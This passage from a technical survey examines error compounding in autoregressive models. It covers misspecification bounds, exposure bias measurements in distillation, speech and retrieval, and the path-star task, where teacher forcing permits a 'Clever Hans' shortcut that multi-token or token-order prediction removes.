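A weakness of the compounding argument is that it treats e as fixed. When the model class is well specified, training limits the proportion of sequences that contain any disagreement, and this limit stays the same as sequences get longer.

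The result can be weaker for human text, which is not deterministic. If the expert acts randomly, the gap in reward may shrink only in proportion to 1/√n instead of 1/n. The bound still doesn't depend on H when each answer gets a single reward, but when every step is rewarded, the number of sequences needed can grow with H². The result also requires that the size of the model class not depend on H. Transformers meet this condition because they use the same parameters at every position. With separate parameters for each position, log |Π| grows with H, and the quadratic bound returns when every step is rewarded.

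The bound is also too loose to be practical for large models. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters has a log |Π| of about 11 billion, so the bound is uninformative until the training set contains more sequences than that. It is still useful for showing how error depends on length. The bound that Yang and colleagues proved for simplified transformers also suggests that this dependence is weak, since it grows only with the logarithm of the length.

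### Walking, video games and brackets

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction in four environments. In each one, an expert neural network produced the training data. The learner had the same architecture but started from random weights, so its policy class contained the expert. They scaled the rewards to keep the expert's average reward from growing with the horizon.

In Walker2d, where a simulated stick figure learns to walk, the gap between expert and learner stayed about the same as the horizon H rose from 50 to 500. In the Atari game Beamrider, the gap shrank slightly, perhaps because longer episodes contain more examples. In a simple driving task, the learner did slightly worse at longer horizons.

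Their language task was to complete strings of three kinds of brackets, closing each one in the right order. Both expert and learner were small transformers with six layers, and the reward was 1 for a valid string and 0 otherwise. The gap grew with H for a fixed number of training sequences, so the only language experiment of the four did not show errors independent of length. Foster and colleagues attribute this to longer strings requiring a more complex model, and support this by showing that the product of the sizes of the expert's weight matrices, a rough measure of complexity, also rose with H. The result is consistent with the theorem, which holds the model class constant, whereas real tasks may get harder as they get longer.

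### When no model in the class is right

A language model has limited capacity and must represent text from millions of writers, so the class of distributions it can represent probably does not contain the true one. There is experimental evidence that this misspecification contributes more to error growth than a shortage of data does. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) tested cloning in tasks where the learner sees only part of the state, and found that the error of cloning grew strongly with the horizon. Foster and colleagues had found little growth in similar tasks with a well-specified class, so the later paper suggests that misspecification is the more fundamental cause.

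Rohatgi and colleagues proved that misspecification can have this effect. Since the learner can no longer match the truth, they compare it with the best model in the class:

D²(P̂, P*) ≤ C × min D²(P, P*) + statistical error

The minimum is over all models in the class, and the statistical error vanishes as n grows. C is the approximation factor. If C were 1, training with enough data would do as well as the best model in the class. For teacher forcing with the log loss, C grows at least in proportion to H, and it can be infinite if some models give zero probability to sequences that occur.

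For example, suppose one document in 1,000 consists only of garbled symbols, and the other 999 contain none. Each model in the class writes perfect clean text, but replaces each token with a garbled one with a fixed probability w. No such model can match the true distribution, because w is the same whether or not the prefix is garbled. The log loss is lowest at w = 0.001, the overall frequency of garbled tokens. A model with a much smaller w would write much better text, but its loss on the garbled documents would be very high.

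| Document length | Clean documents from the fitted model | D² of the fitted model | D² with w close to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 99% | 0.011 | 0.001 |
| 100 tokens | 90% | 0.099 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 tokens | 37% | 0.788 | 0.001 |

The fitted model produces the right number of garbled tokens overall, but it scatters them across documents that should be clean. Most of its 1,000-token documents contain at least one. This is the constant error rate from the compounding argument. Here it arises because the model class is too simple for the data, so more data of the same kind would not help.

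Changing the loss function can only partly limit how C grows with H. Rohatgi and colleagues show that a more robust loss can keep C roughly proportional to H, but that no sum of per-token losses can do better in the worst case. The training data contain enough information to avoid the growth. The ρ-estimator, which compares models over whole sequences, achieves a constant C, but the optimisation it requires is impractical for large models. For a simple class of linear models with a two-token vocabulary, they can divide the factor H by any chosen constant K, though the computation required rises steeply with K. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm for linear models can remove the growth with H almost entirely.

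### A different measure moves the horizon

Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026) argue in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL* that C grows because error is measured by Hellinger distance. They instead use the KL divergence between the two distributions over whole sequences, which cross-entropy training minimises. With this measure, C can be arbitrarily close to 1 at any horizon. The KL divergence of a sequence is exactly the sum of the divergences at each step, averaged over correct prefixes, whereas the squared Hellinger distance equals such a sum only up to a factor that can reach H.

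The statistical error must then grow at least in proportion to H. Xu and colleagues prefer this because more data reduces statistical error but not approximation error.

Both theorems are correct, and both apply to the garbled documents. The fitted model has the smallest KL divergence in its class, so C is 1. But that divergence rises from 0.07 at 10 tokens to 7.9 at 1,000, so the documents can be garbled even when C is 1. Hellinger distance is more informative here for judging how good the generated text will be. As Rohatgi and colleagues point out, it limits the loss in any quality score between 0 and 1, while a KL divergence of 7.9 is too large to give a useful limit.

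Sequence length matters again in another 2026 result, which gives the learner a different goal. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) assume that the expert acts on random noise with probability η at each step, and that the learner should match the expert without the noise. Even if the learner knows η, the number of training sequences it needs can grow like 1/(1 − η)ᴴ for sequences of H steps. With η = 0.01, that factor is about 7 for 200 steps and 23,000 for 1,000. The factor is one divided by the proportion of sequences without any noise, which is the compounding formula applied to the training data. If the learner can instead ask the noisy expert what to do after prefixes the learner generated, the growth is only polynomial. This is consistent with the result of Foster and colleagues, who only ask the learner to do as well as the expert that produced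 the data, mistakes included.

All these bounds concern discrete actions, such as tokens. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) reports that in continuous control, imitating a deterministic expert is harder and log loss is not enough. Results from robotics therefore don't apply directly to text.

### Does training on correct prefixes teach recovery?

Many fine-tuning researchers think that teacher forcing leaves a problem that fitting the training data better cannot fix. In *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority*, Shen, Qin and colleagues (2026) write that "the model never learns to recover from failure", because training replaces every wrong token before the next prediction. They argue that when the model makes mistakes in use, it keeps reasoning from its errors as if they were correct. *A Recipe for Long-Context Reasoning in Large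 Language Models* (2026) makes the same criticism and predicts that the damage will be worst in long outputs.

A prefix that never occurs in the data adds nothing to the loss, so training does not directly control what the model does after that prefix. But the model may still recover from an error that produces such a prefix, because it uses the same parameters for every prefix, and what it learns from one can carry over to another. For example, Jordan's network returned to the square path it had learned even when it started from points it had never been trained on.

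The "correct" prefixes used in teacher forcing come from the data, and they can contain mistakes. If the data include a wrong calculation followed by "wait, that should be 12", teacher forcing trains the model to write the correction after the mistake. Text from the web contains many such passages, so it is too strong to say that teacher forcing never exposes a model to mistakes. That claim may be nearly true of a particular fine-tuning dataset, since polished solutions written for fine-tuning may contain very few.

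In Foster and colleagues' setting, a cloned learner with enough data departs from the expert rarely enough that it doesn't need to know how to recover. Even there, learning to recover can greatly reduce the data needed. They construct a two-step problem in which the expert's behaviour is very complicated at the first step, but a simple action at the second can repair any mistake. A learner that only sees the expert's sequences has to master the complicated step, while one that can ask the expert what to do after making a mistake learns the repair in a few attempts.

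The optimistic theory therefore holds when the model class contains the true distribution, the data are plentiful and training finds the best model. Training may fail to find it for reasons unrelated to sequence length. The critics' case is strongest for a small model that learns from limited, polished examples on tasks where one wrong step spoils the rest. Training on the model's own prefixes, the obvious response, does not automatically stop error from growing with length, because the lower bound by Rohatgi and colleagues also covers the per-token losses used when a learner asks an expert what to do in states the learner itself has reached.

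## How large is the gap in systems that have been measured?

Exposure bias is hard to measure in models of human writing because nobody has the correct distribution over next tokens for every possible prefix, including bad ones. The obvious test compares a model's errors when it is given correct prefixes with its errors when it continues its own text. But once the model departs from the reference text, the reference can't be used to identify errors. If the reference is "The dog chased the ball" and the model has written "The cat", the reference contains no correct third word.

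In distillation, researchers train a small model (the student) to imitate a larger one (the teacher). This teacher is unrelated to the one in "teacher forcing". The teacher gives next-token probabilities after any prefix, and researchers can compare these with the student's. Two recent measurements of exposure bias in text come from distillation, so they describe how far a student departs from its teacher, not from human writers.

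### Excess accumulated error

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, introduced the measure that both of these studies use, excess accumulated error. Dhakal, Jinadu and colleagues (2026), in *DISTILLLENS*, define it with two quantities. Let p be the teacher, q the student and l the length of the output:

- R(l) is the sum of KL(p ‖ q) over positions 1 to l, with prefixes that the student wrote.
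- ε(l) is the mean of KL(p ‖ q) over the same positions, with prefixes that the teacher wrote.

excess accumulated error = (R(l) − l × ε(l)) / (l × ε(l)) × 100%

Suppose the student diverges from the teacher by 0.2 per token after the teacher's prefixes. Over 100 tokens, the expected total is 20. If the divergence after the student's own prefixes totals 30, the excess is (30 − 20) / 20, or 50%. An excess of zero means the student diverges from the teacher by the same average amount after either kind of prefix.

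Teacher-forced training reduces l × ε(l) if the training data came from the teacher, but it does not directly control R(l). Arora and colleagues concluded that perplexity does not capture the accumulation of errors, which is expected because it is measured only on correct prefixes.

The measure isolates the effect of the prefix fairly well, because the student, the teacher and the error metric stay the same and both totals include the student's ordinary modelling error. The result still depends on how the student picks its tokens, since greedy decoding and random sampling lead to different prefixes.

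A percentage can also be misleading, because it can rise even when a student improves after both kinds of prefix. For example, if the student's totals fall from 30 and 20 to 16 and 10, its excess rises from 50% to 60%.

Agreement with the teacher doesn't guarantee good text either. If the student keeps repeating a phrase, both models may predict the next repetition with near certainty. If they assign it probabilities of 0.99 and 0.98, and all other tokens are counted as one alternative, the divergence is only about 0.003 per token, so a worthless passage can lower the measured excess. The teacher's predictions may also be unreliable after a prefix that it would never have generated, which is also a problem in on-policy distillation.

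### About 30% in distilled models

In *Beyond Next-Token Alignment*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured the excess in models that answer questions about images. The teacher models had 7 to 8 billion parameters and the students 0.5 to 1.7 billion. For the test, they set aside 1,000 training examples with responses longer than 100 tokens. The excess rose quickly and then levelled off at around 30%, both after ordinary fine-tuning and after standard distillation on correct prefixes.

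The levelling off is relevant to the dispute about compounding errors. In the table below, a student diverges from its teacher by 0.1 per token when it continues the teacher's prefixes. When it continues its own, the divergence per token is higher, either by a constant 0.03 or by an amount that grows steadily with position.

| Tokens | Expected total | Total and excess with a constant addition | Total and excess with a growing addition |
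|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 13 (30%) | 13 (30%) |
| 200 | 20 | 26 (30%) | 32 (60%) |
| 400 | 40 | 52 (30%) | 88 (120%) |

Quadratic growth would make the percentage climb with length. A plateau fits the constant addition, which is also the pattern expected of a learner that makes mistakes but can recover from them. Chen and colleagues present a second plot as a sign of error propagation. In it, the absolute gap between errors on the student's own prefixes and errors on correct ones widens with length. But the absolute gap widens in both cases in the table, from 3 to 12 even with the constant addition, so the plot doesn't show which case applies.

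The 30% figure applies to small students on inputs that resemble their training data. It may be different for much larger models or unfamiliar kinds of input.

Chen and colleagues also trained students to match the teacher one step off the correct path, after tokens that the student had sampled. This kept the excess between −10% and 10%. They interpret the negative values in one place as a sign that the student follows the teacher especially closely on its own prefixes, and in another as a sign that some exposure bias persists. The second reading is odd because exposure bias is supposed to make this measure positive, but it does reflect a real difference between the two kinds of prefix.

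Adding this training to standard distillation raised the average score on six benchmarks from 65.0 to 66.4. Several of these benchmarks require only a choice between options or a very short answer, so there are few earlier tokens that could be wrong. The higher score is therefore weak evidence about whether a smaller excess improves long answers.

Dhakal and colleagues trained text-only students to follow instructions, on sequences of up to 512 tokens. The students were two versions of GPT-2, with 120 and 340 million parameters, and a Llama model with 1.1 billion. They plot the excess against length without stating percentages, and describe it as significantly lower for their method than for standard distillation.

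Their method trains the student on fixed texts, as standard distillation does, and never on its own prefixes, but it also makes the student's intermediate layers match the teacher's. If the excess still fell, its size does not depend only on which prefixes the student saw in training. The smaller GPT-2 student's average score for overlap with reference answers also rose, from 17.2 to 21.1, close to the 21.3 of the best on-policy method they tested. But that score reflects every kind of improvement, so we cannot tell from it how much the lower excess contributed.

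### Doubled word errors in speech

Della Libera, Subakan and Ravanelli (2025), in *Autoregressive Speech Enhancement via Acoustic Tokens*, found a larger gap in speech enhancement, which means removing noise from a recording. Their system converts the noisy recording into tokens. A model with about 20 million parameters then predicts the tokens of the clean version step by step, using the noisy tokens and the preceding clean tokens.

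The test used 872 utterances from VoiceBank, a collection of noisy speech, by two speakers who were not in the training data. A speech recogniser transcribed each output and the matching clean recording, and the word error rate in the table is the difference between the two transcripts, as a percentage. EnCodec and DAC tokens preserve the detail of the sound, while WavLM tokens mainly represent its linguistic content. Vocos is an alternative program for turning EnCodec tokens back into sound.

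| Tokens | Correct prefixes | Own prefixes | Own prefixes after refinement | Model without prefixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnCodec | 18.29 | 37.50 | 23.97 | 30.21 |
| EnCodec with Vocos | 15.79 | 32.75 | 21.69 | 22.04 |
| DAC | 27.32 | 55.96 | 31.69 | 31.18 |
| WavLM | 20.81 | 27.73 | 22.77 | 22.39 |

When the model uses its own prefixes, errors roughly double with EnCodec and DAC and rise by a third with WavLM. Della Libera and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of tokens per time step. EnCodec and DAC need four, which the model predicts in parallel, so at least one is more likely to be wrong. If each token had an independent 5% chance of error, about 19% of four-token steps would contain a mistake, compared with 5% for a single token.

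The doubling overstates exposure bias, however, because correct prefixes reveal part of the answer. The first half of a cleanly spoken word is a strong clue to the second half, and the system doesn't have that clue when deployed. Even an ideal model, unaffected by its own mistakes, would do worse without it. Excess accumulated error avoids this problem by comparing the student with a teacher given the same prefix.

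The last column gives a better comparison, with models of about the same size that predict every clean token from the noisy recording alone. An autoregressive model could in principle do about as well by ignoring its prefix. But the teacher-forced models did worse with all four kinds of output, by between 5 and 25 percentage points, so relying on their own earlier tokens made their output worse.

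The refinement switched off teacher forcing for the last five passes through the training data. It closed between 65% and 85% of the gap between the first two columns. Missing information cannot explain the part of the gap that it closed, because the refined model has no correct prefixes to draw on either. Some of the gain may come from the additional training, though.

The decoding method and the metric also affect the size of the measured gap. The free-running models used beam search, which keeps several candidate sequences and favours the one with the highest total probability, so the decoding method changed along with the prefix. The metric matters even more. For EnCodec, the word errors doubled, but the output still sounded like clean speech, and an automatic estimate of sound quality fell only from 3.17 to 3.15.

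### Retrieval, where correct prefixes trained better

*S²LMR* (Hu and Ji, 2026) studies a system that searches a long document for the passages needed to answer a question. The system picks one passage at a time and adds it to the query before the next search, so the passages already found serve as the prefix. The main test is a task from the BabiLong benchmark, with three relevant facts hidden in up to 10 million tokens of unrelated text.

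Beam Retriever trained its later searches on passages that its own earlier searches had selected, partly because of concern about exposure bias. Hu and Ji later compared this approach with training on correct passages. At the training length of about 2,000 tokens, the two methods differed by at most 0.04 in the proportion of questions for which they found all the facts. The difference grew with document length. As the number of candidate passages rose from 100 to 400,000, the failure rate of the first search rose from 0.4% to 10% for the model trained on its own selections, but stayed below 3% for the matched model trained on correct passages.

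Exposure bias can't explain these failures, because they happened in the first search, when the system has only the question and no earlier choice can have misled it. The likely cause is that training later searches on wrong passages, which Hu and Ji describe as noisy supervision, harmed the network that all the searches share. The harm appears when the system has to rank the correct passage against hundreds of thousands of others. In a related comparison on 100 held-out questions, the model trained on predicted passages ranked a wrong passage above the correct one in 12 cases, and its counterpart did so in 4, so some of these differences come from only a few examples.

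The experiment thus measures the downside of one remedy but not the gap itself. Its results do limit how large the gap could be. The complete system, running on its own earlier choices, still found all three facts in more than 95% of cases at 10 million tokens, so perfect prefixes would have added less than five percentage points.

### Earlier findings on text and translation

Researchers disagreed about the size of the effect well before these measurements. Schmidt argued in 2019 that the underlying problem was generalisation, since a model that has learned well should also cope with prefixes it has not seen. Dhakal and colleagues later reduced the excess without changing the training prefixes, which fits this view.

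Tianxing He and colleagues tested for exposure bias in open-ended text by giving language models prefixes from real documents and prefixes written by the models themselves, then comparing the continuations. The difference was smaller than the usual account of exposure bias predicts, and they suggested that models can recover from their own distortions. The experiment changes the prefix directly, but it scores the continuation as writing, so it barely penalizes a model for drifting from one sensible topic to another.

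In 2020, Wang and Sennrich found a clearer harm in machine translation, where they studied hallucinations, fluent translations that have little to do with the source sentence. Hallucinations become more common when the test sentences come from a different domain than the training data. Training on the model's own sampled translations reduced them, and Wang and Sennrich concluded that exposure bias was partly to blame. This training also replaced the likelihood objective with a score for whole translations, so the improvement cannot be attributed only to training on the model's own prefixes.

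Arora and colleagues later reported that accumulated errors do lead to poor text, and linked them to faults such as repetition and incoherence. Their conclusion is compatible with small effects found in other studies, because a model can recover from most deviations and still sometimes get stuck in a loop.

### Why text, speech and retrieval differ

The size of the gap depends a lot on how many outputs are acceptable. A model that writes "cat" instead of "dog" in a story can continue with a good story about a cat. A speech enhancement model has to reproduce what one person said, and a translation model has to stay faithful to the source sentence, so a departure from the reference that would be harmless in a story can be an error in these tasks.

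The size of the effect also depends on how heavily the model relies on its prefix. Neighbouring moments of speech are closely related, so in teacher-forced training the previous clean tokens are a reliable guide to the next one, and the model has less need to learn from the noisy recording. In use, the previous tokens become unreliable, but the recording still provides new evidence at every step. This probably explains why a short period of training without correct prefixes helped so much. A translation model under domain shift may have the opposite problem, because the source sentence is unfamiliar and the model's own previous words are easier to follow.

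Errors have much less opportunity to accumulate in retrieval. The BabiLong task takes three steps, whereas the image-question responses run to more than 100 tokens. After a wrong choice, the query still contains the original question, and the candidates still include the missing passage. Training on wrong choices to prepare the system for rare mistakes can then do more harm than the mistakes themselves.

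## Can teacher forcing keep a model from learning a task at all?

Exposure bias affects a model that predicts well from correct prefixes but less well from its own. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that on some tasks, teacher forcing doesn't produce a good predictor in the first place. The model then fails on new examples of the same kind it trained on. Compounding errors can't explain this failure, because it occurs at the first token the model has to choose.

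### The path-star task

The test uses a path-star graph, a set of nodes joined by arrows in which several separate arms lead away from one start node. The model receives a list of all the arrows in random order, followed by the start node and a goal node, which is always the last node of an arm. It has to write out the path from start to goal.

For example, a graph with start node Q might have three arms:

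- Q → K → D → R
- Q → C → M → H
- Q → T → F → B

If the goal is H, the correct answer is Q, C, M, H. The model receives the graph as nine separate arrows in a jumbled order rather than arm by arm, such as M → H, Q → K, F → B. Every graph has new random labels, so remembering which node followed which in an earlier graph doesn't help.

The only real choice in the task is whether to go from Q to K, C or T. The choice is easiest to make by working backward from H. The only arrow into H comes from M, and the only arrow into M comes from C, which is next to Q. But the model has to write C before M and H, so it must trace the path backward internally before it writes the first step.

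### The Clever Hans cheat

Teacher forcing makes every node after the first step easy to predict, because the model always receives the correct previous node.

| Node to predict | Path revealed so far | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| C | Q | Trace back from H to find the right arm |
| M | Q, C | Find the arrow that starts at C |
| H | Q, C, M | Find the arrow that starts at M |

Bachmann and Nagarajan call the lookup in the last two rows the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to involuntary cues from his trainer. Here, the revealed nodes are the cues. The lookup gives the right answer on every training example, so more data doesn't make the model less likely to use it.

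This shortcut relies on a link between one part of the answer and the next, so it fails even on familiar questions once the model has to write the first part by itself. The shortcuts that researchers usually worry about rely instead on a link between the question and the answer, and they tend to fail when the questions change.

Once a model has learned the lookup, the later nodes have almost no loss and contribute almost nothing to the gradient. Only the loss on the first step still rewards tracing the path backward.

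This failure can occur even when the average loss is low. Suppose a model follows arrows perfectly but splits its probability evenly between the arms. In a graph with two arms and paths of 20 nodes, it predicts 18 of the 19 nodes after the start with certainty and guesses the other. Its teacher-forced accuracy is 97% and its mean loss is 0.036, but half of the paths it writes end at the wrong node.

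### Why the search might take exponential time

Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that a single node is not enough supervision, even though the model has to get it right on every training example. Finding that node takes a chain of operations, they argue, and the loss rewards only a complete chain.

Suppose the model could use any of K operations at each step, such as "find the node before this one" or "find the node two places later in the list". If the solution needs l operations in the right order, there are Kˡ possible combinations. With K = 10, that is 1,000 combinations for three steps and 10¹⁹ for 19 steps. One wrong operation leads to an arbitrary node, so a model with two of its three steps right guesses the first node no better than a model with none right. Partial progress therefore doesn't lower the loss, and the model has to try combinations blindly. It could have learned the steps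 one at a time from the intermediate nodes, but it already uses the cheat to predict those nodes.

Bachmann and Nagarajan do not give a formal proof, and they list conditions under which the argument fails:

- The learner may have a helpful bias. If it favours repeating the same operation at every step, which is the right solution here, it has to try only K options.
- Pretraining may already have taught it to find paths step by step.
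- There may be so few possible graphs that the training set covers them and memorising is enough.
- The task may have a parallel solution. A network can join pairs of arrows into two-step links, then join those into four-step links, and so on, so it doesn't need to learn a long sequence of separate operations.

The path-star task has both a repeated operation and a parallel solution, so it is a poor fit for the exponential argument it illustrates. Path length also cannot fully explain why models fail to learn the task. Bachmann and Nagarajan expected the first step to be easy to learn when a path has only three nodes, because that step is then one arrow away from the goal. Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2026), in *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling*, trained a small transformer on 300,000 such graphs with three arms, and it reached 33.8%, about what guessing would achieve.

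### What the models learned

Bachmann and Nagarajan used 200,000 training examples for each type of graph, with 100 possible node labels. The number and length of the arms were the same in training and testing. They trained a 12-layer transformer and Mamba, a recurrent architecture, from scratch, and fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an older pretrained language model. They trained the models that needed less compute for up to 500 passes through the data to check whether the solution would emerge late.

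Even when they fitted the training set perfectly, all three models solved about 1/d of new graphs with d arms, the rate expected from guessing the arm. The table gives the percentage of new graphs that GPT-2 Large solved after each of three kinds of training. Path length includes the start node.

| Arms | Path length | Ordinary teacher forcing | Reversed path | No revealed nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
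| 2 | 5 | 48.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 5 | 5 | 19.4 | 99.6 | 99.0 |
| 10 | 5 | 10.3 | 99.8 | 97.8 |
| 20 | 5 | 3.5 | 99.9 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 20 | 49.2 | 99.9 | 0.0 |

When the path is reversed, the model writes H, M, C, Q. Each node is then one lookup away from the one before it, so teacher forcing is harmless. The near-perfect scores show that the network can learn the necessary lookups and that the order of the answer causes the difficulty. The two smaller models also scored at least 96% with reversed paths, except on graphs with 20 arms, where they scored zero. They could not fit the training data for those graphs with ordinary training either, so these zero scores are not evidence about planning.

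The last column shows the results when dummy tokens replaced the revealed path in the input, so the model had to predict C, M and H from the prompt alone, in both training and testing. This removes the cheat, and GPT-2 Large then solved several graphs it had failed on before. It learned the later nodes first and worked backward. But models are hard to train this way. Mamba failed on every graph, and the small transformer succeeded only on the smallest.

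Bachmann and Nagarajan ran three further tests to narrow down the cause. In the first, they replaced the model's opening choice with a random neighbour of the start node. In graphs with up to ten arms, the models followed that neighbour's arm to its end at least 96% of the time. In the example graph, a model given Q, K would continue with D, R, even though the prompt names H as the goal.

They also gave the small transformer the correct first step and let it generate the rest. It completed nearly every path, even with arms of length 40, which rules out compounding errors as the main cause. They then trained GPT-2 Large to predict only the first step, with the rest of the path removed. This made the cheat impossible, but accuracy was still close to 1/d. The cheat therefore seems to do harm by using up the supervision the model needs to find a solution, rather than by pulling the model away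 from one it would otherwise find.

Bachmann and Nagarajan conclude that no program wrapped around the trained model can recover a good plan. This is too strong for their own task, where a program could force each possible first step, let the model follow the arm, and keep the path that ends at the goal. That works because the model follows arrows reliably and the right answer is easy to recognise, which may not be true of harder planning tasks.

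### Small changes make the task learnable

*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) shows that the failure also appears in very small graphs. Eight-layer transformers trained on 100 million newly generated examples, with the start and goal placed before the list of arrows, still could not solve a graph of nine nodes. The dispute is about what this failure implies. Frydenlund shows that minor changes to the data make the task learnable, mostly with the usual loss and teacher forcing, and argues that the failure is therefore weak evidence against next-token training in general.

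One change is to mask some of the revealed nodes at random, or to replace them with random ones. (Replacement is similar to scheduled sampling, which mixes the model's own tokens into the training prefix, but simpler.) Suppose C is hidden when the model has to predict M. The model can't look up the arrow from C, so it has to find M by going back one step from H. Predicting C takes two such steps, so the masked example teaches part of the method for predicting C.

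Frydenlund calls this decomposition, and considers it more important than blocking the cheat. Several of the other successful changes leave the cheat available:

- The prompt names a random node on the correct arm as the target instead of always naming the last one. Some targets are then only one or two steps from the start.
- The training set mixes arms of different lengths.
- The model trains on graphs whose arms branch in a particular way, and then takes the test on ordinary path-star graphs.

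All of these give the model easier versions of the backward search. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained only on path-star graphs of one size to rule out problems with unfamiliar inputs, but this also removed the easier versions.

The order of the arrows also matters, because the causal mask lets information flow only forward through the prompt. If M → H comes before C → M, the model has to combine them differently than if it comes after. When Frydenlund kept each arm's arrows in order but still mixed the arms together, some models learned the task without any other change.

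Frydenlund also questions whether the task tests planning. In one experiment, models first had to write out each arm's first node paired with its last. They learned to identify and sort the first and last nodes but usually could not match them, and only 4 of 80 runs solved the task. Matching a given first node with its last node requires following arrows without choosing between arms, so the difficulty seems to lie in reconstructing an arm from shuffled pieces.

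These methods worked on small graphs but became less reliable as the number or length of the arms grew. The setup was also more favourable than the original, with fresh training examples and only as many labels as nodes. When Frydenlund restored the original conditions and used random targets, 3 of 20 runs succeeded. Frydenlund also does not explain why a model needs the easier versions, so it remains unclear why the first step is so hard to learn on its own.

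In both accounts, the model fails to learn the first step because the rest of the answer provides no useful supervision for it. The accounts differ on how often this happens outside the puzzle. Text on the web contains problems of many sizes, often with intermediate results, which resembles the conditions under which Frydenlund's models succeeded. A narrow fine-tuning set with one fixed format is closer to the original task.

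### Predicting several tokens at once

Multi-token prediction changes what the model predicts and leaves the prefixes correct. The network has k output heads, and from each prefix they predict the next k tokens:

L = −(1/T) Σₜ (1/k) Σₘ log pₘ(yₜ₊ₘ | y₁, …, yₜ)

Here m runs from 1 to k, T is the number of positions, and pₘ is the distribution from head m. With k = 1, this is ordinary next-token training. When the model generates text, it can use the first head alone.

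With three heads, the model in the example must predict C, M and H as soon as it reaches Q. It can copy H from the prompt. M is one step back from H, and C is one step further back. The heads share most of the network, so training the later heads can help it learn operations that the first head needs. The cheat still works for the first head at later positions, but it no longer works for all the targets.

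In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this on graphs with two arms and five-node paths. With 500,000 training examples, predicting two tokens was enough for 100% accuracy, while next-token training stayed at 50%. Zuhri and colleagues found that harder graphs need more heads. Their accuracies, in percent, include those for token order prediction, their own method.

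| Training target | 3 arms, length 3 | 3 arms, length 5 | 5 arms, length 3 | 5 arms, length 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 33.8 | 32.5 | 19.5 | 0.1 |
| Next two tokens | 100 | 59.0 | 19.6 | 0.1 |
| Next four tokens | 100 | 100 | 100 | 19.5 |
| Next token and token order | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

On paths of length 5, four heads reach from the start node to the goal, which probably helps because the prompt gives the goal. Guessing an arm would score 20%, so the models that scored 0.1% had not even learned to follow arrows. Bachmann and Nagarajan's models had learned this on graphs of the same shape, so the last column partly reflects the training setup.

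Zuhri and colleagues also tried the version of multi-token prediction from DeepSeek-V3, a large language model released in 2024. With either two or four heads, this version solved only the graphs with paths of length 3. Its later heads receive the correct intermediate tokens, which makes the cheat possible again. That may explain why it failed on longer paths, but not why it succeeded on short ones.

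Multi-token prediction can help even when there is no cheat to remove. Huang and colleagues built a binary tree task in which every node before the goal branches, so the node revealed by teacher forcing never determines the next one. On this task, next-token training improved with more data and larger models, as expected from Bachmann and Nagarajan's explanation. Multi-token prediction still did better in most settings, especially with little data or a small model.

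### How a model learns to trace the path backward

Huang and colleagues proved how multi-token prediction can lead to backward tracing in a very small case, a graph with two arms and paths of three nodes. If the arms are Q → C → H and Q → K → R, and the goal is H, the prompt might be

Q K, C H, K R, Q C, H, Q

Each of the first four pairs is an arrow, followed by the goal and then the start. The correct next token is C. A simplified transformer with two attention layers can find it as follows:

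1. In the first layer, each position copies the token just before it. The final Q now carries H, and the H in the pair "C H" carries C.
2. In the second layer, the final position uses the H it carries to find the H in the list of arrows. It then reads what that position carries, which is C.

Both kinds of training could in principle reach this solution, but their gradients differ. With two-token prediction, the second head has to predict H, and in this simplified model it reads directly from the first layer. H always comes immediately before the final Q, so the gradient pushes the first layer to attend one position back, as step 1 requires. The second layer can then learn to match H with its other occurrence.

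With next-token training, the only target at this position is C. The gradient reaches the first layer through an untrained second layer that averages over all positions. C appears in the list of arrows but never just before the final Q, so the gradient lowers the first layer's attention to the previous position and raises it elsewhere. This initially moves the model away from the solution.

The proof covers a favourable case in which the prompt is laid out so that the second head only has to copy, the model's design connects that head to the first layer, and the two layers train one after the other. The result for next-token training gives only the direction of the gradient at the start, so it doesn't prove that training can never recover. It does offer an explanation for failure on short paths, which the exponential growth of the search with path length doesn't explain. Huang and colleagues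 also report similar attention patterns in a standard eight-layer transformer that they trained on graphs with five arms and paths of length 5.

### Predicting internal states or token order

Multi-token prediction requires a model to predict distant tokens exactly, which can be very difficult in ordinary text. After "The dog", many words could come three places later. When Zuhri and colleagues trained a small model with 16 heads, the loss rose steadily with distance. Other researchers have therefore looked for targets that carry information about the future without requiring the model to predict each token at its exact position.

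In next-latent prediction, the target is the transformer's own internal state. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, add a small network during training that takes the transformer's final-layer vector at one position and the correct next token, and predicts the vector at the next position. The transformer predicts a later token from that next vector, so the current vector has to contain information useful further ahead. Teoh and colleagues prove that if the model predicts both tokens and vectors perfectly, each vector summarises everything in the prefix that matters for the rest of the sequence. Next-token training alone doesn't guarantee this, because a transformer can always attend to earlier tokens.

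The experiments used the original path-star conditions, with 200,000 examples and 100 labels. The method solved nearly all test graphs, whether they had two arms of length 10, five of length 5, or seven of length 7. During training, the small network predicted far enough ahead to get from the start node to the goal.

Token order prediction, the method in the last row of Zuhri and colleagues' results, trains a model to predict which tokens are coming soon. Every token that appears within the next W positions gets the score W − r, where r is the distance to its next appearance, and all other tokens get minus infinity. A softmax turns the scores into target weights.

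For example, after "The dog", with a window of three and the continuation "chased the ball", the scores are 2, 1 and 0. The target weights are 0.67 for "chased", 0.24 for "the" and 0.09 for "ball". The model keeps its usual next-token head and loss, and one additional output layer learns to predict the target weights. On a path-star graph, the target weights at the first step mark C, M and H as part of the answer, so the model can learn which arm is right without having to predict each node's exact position.

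### Rearranging the training data

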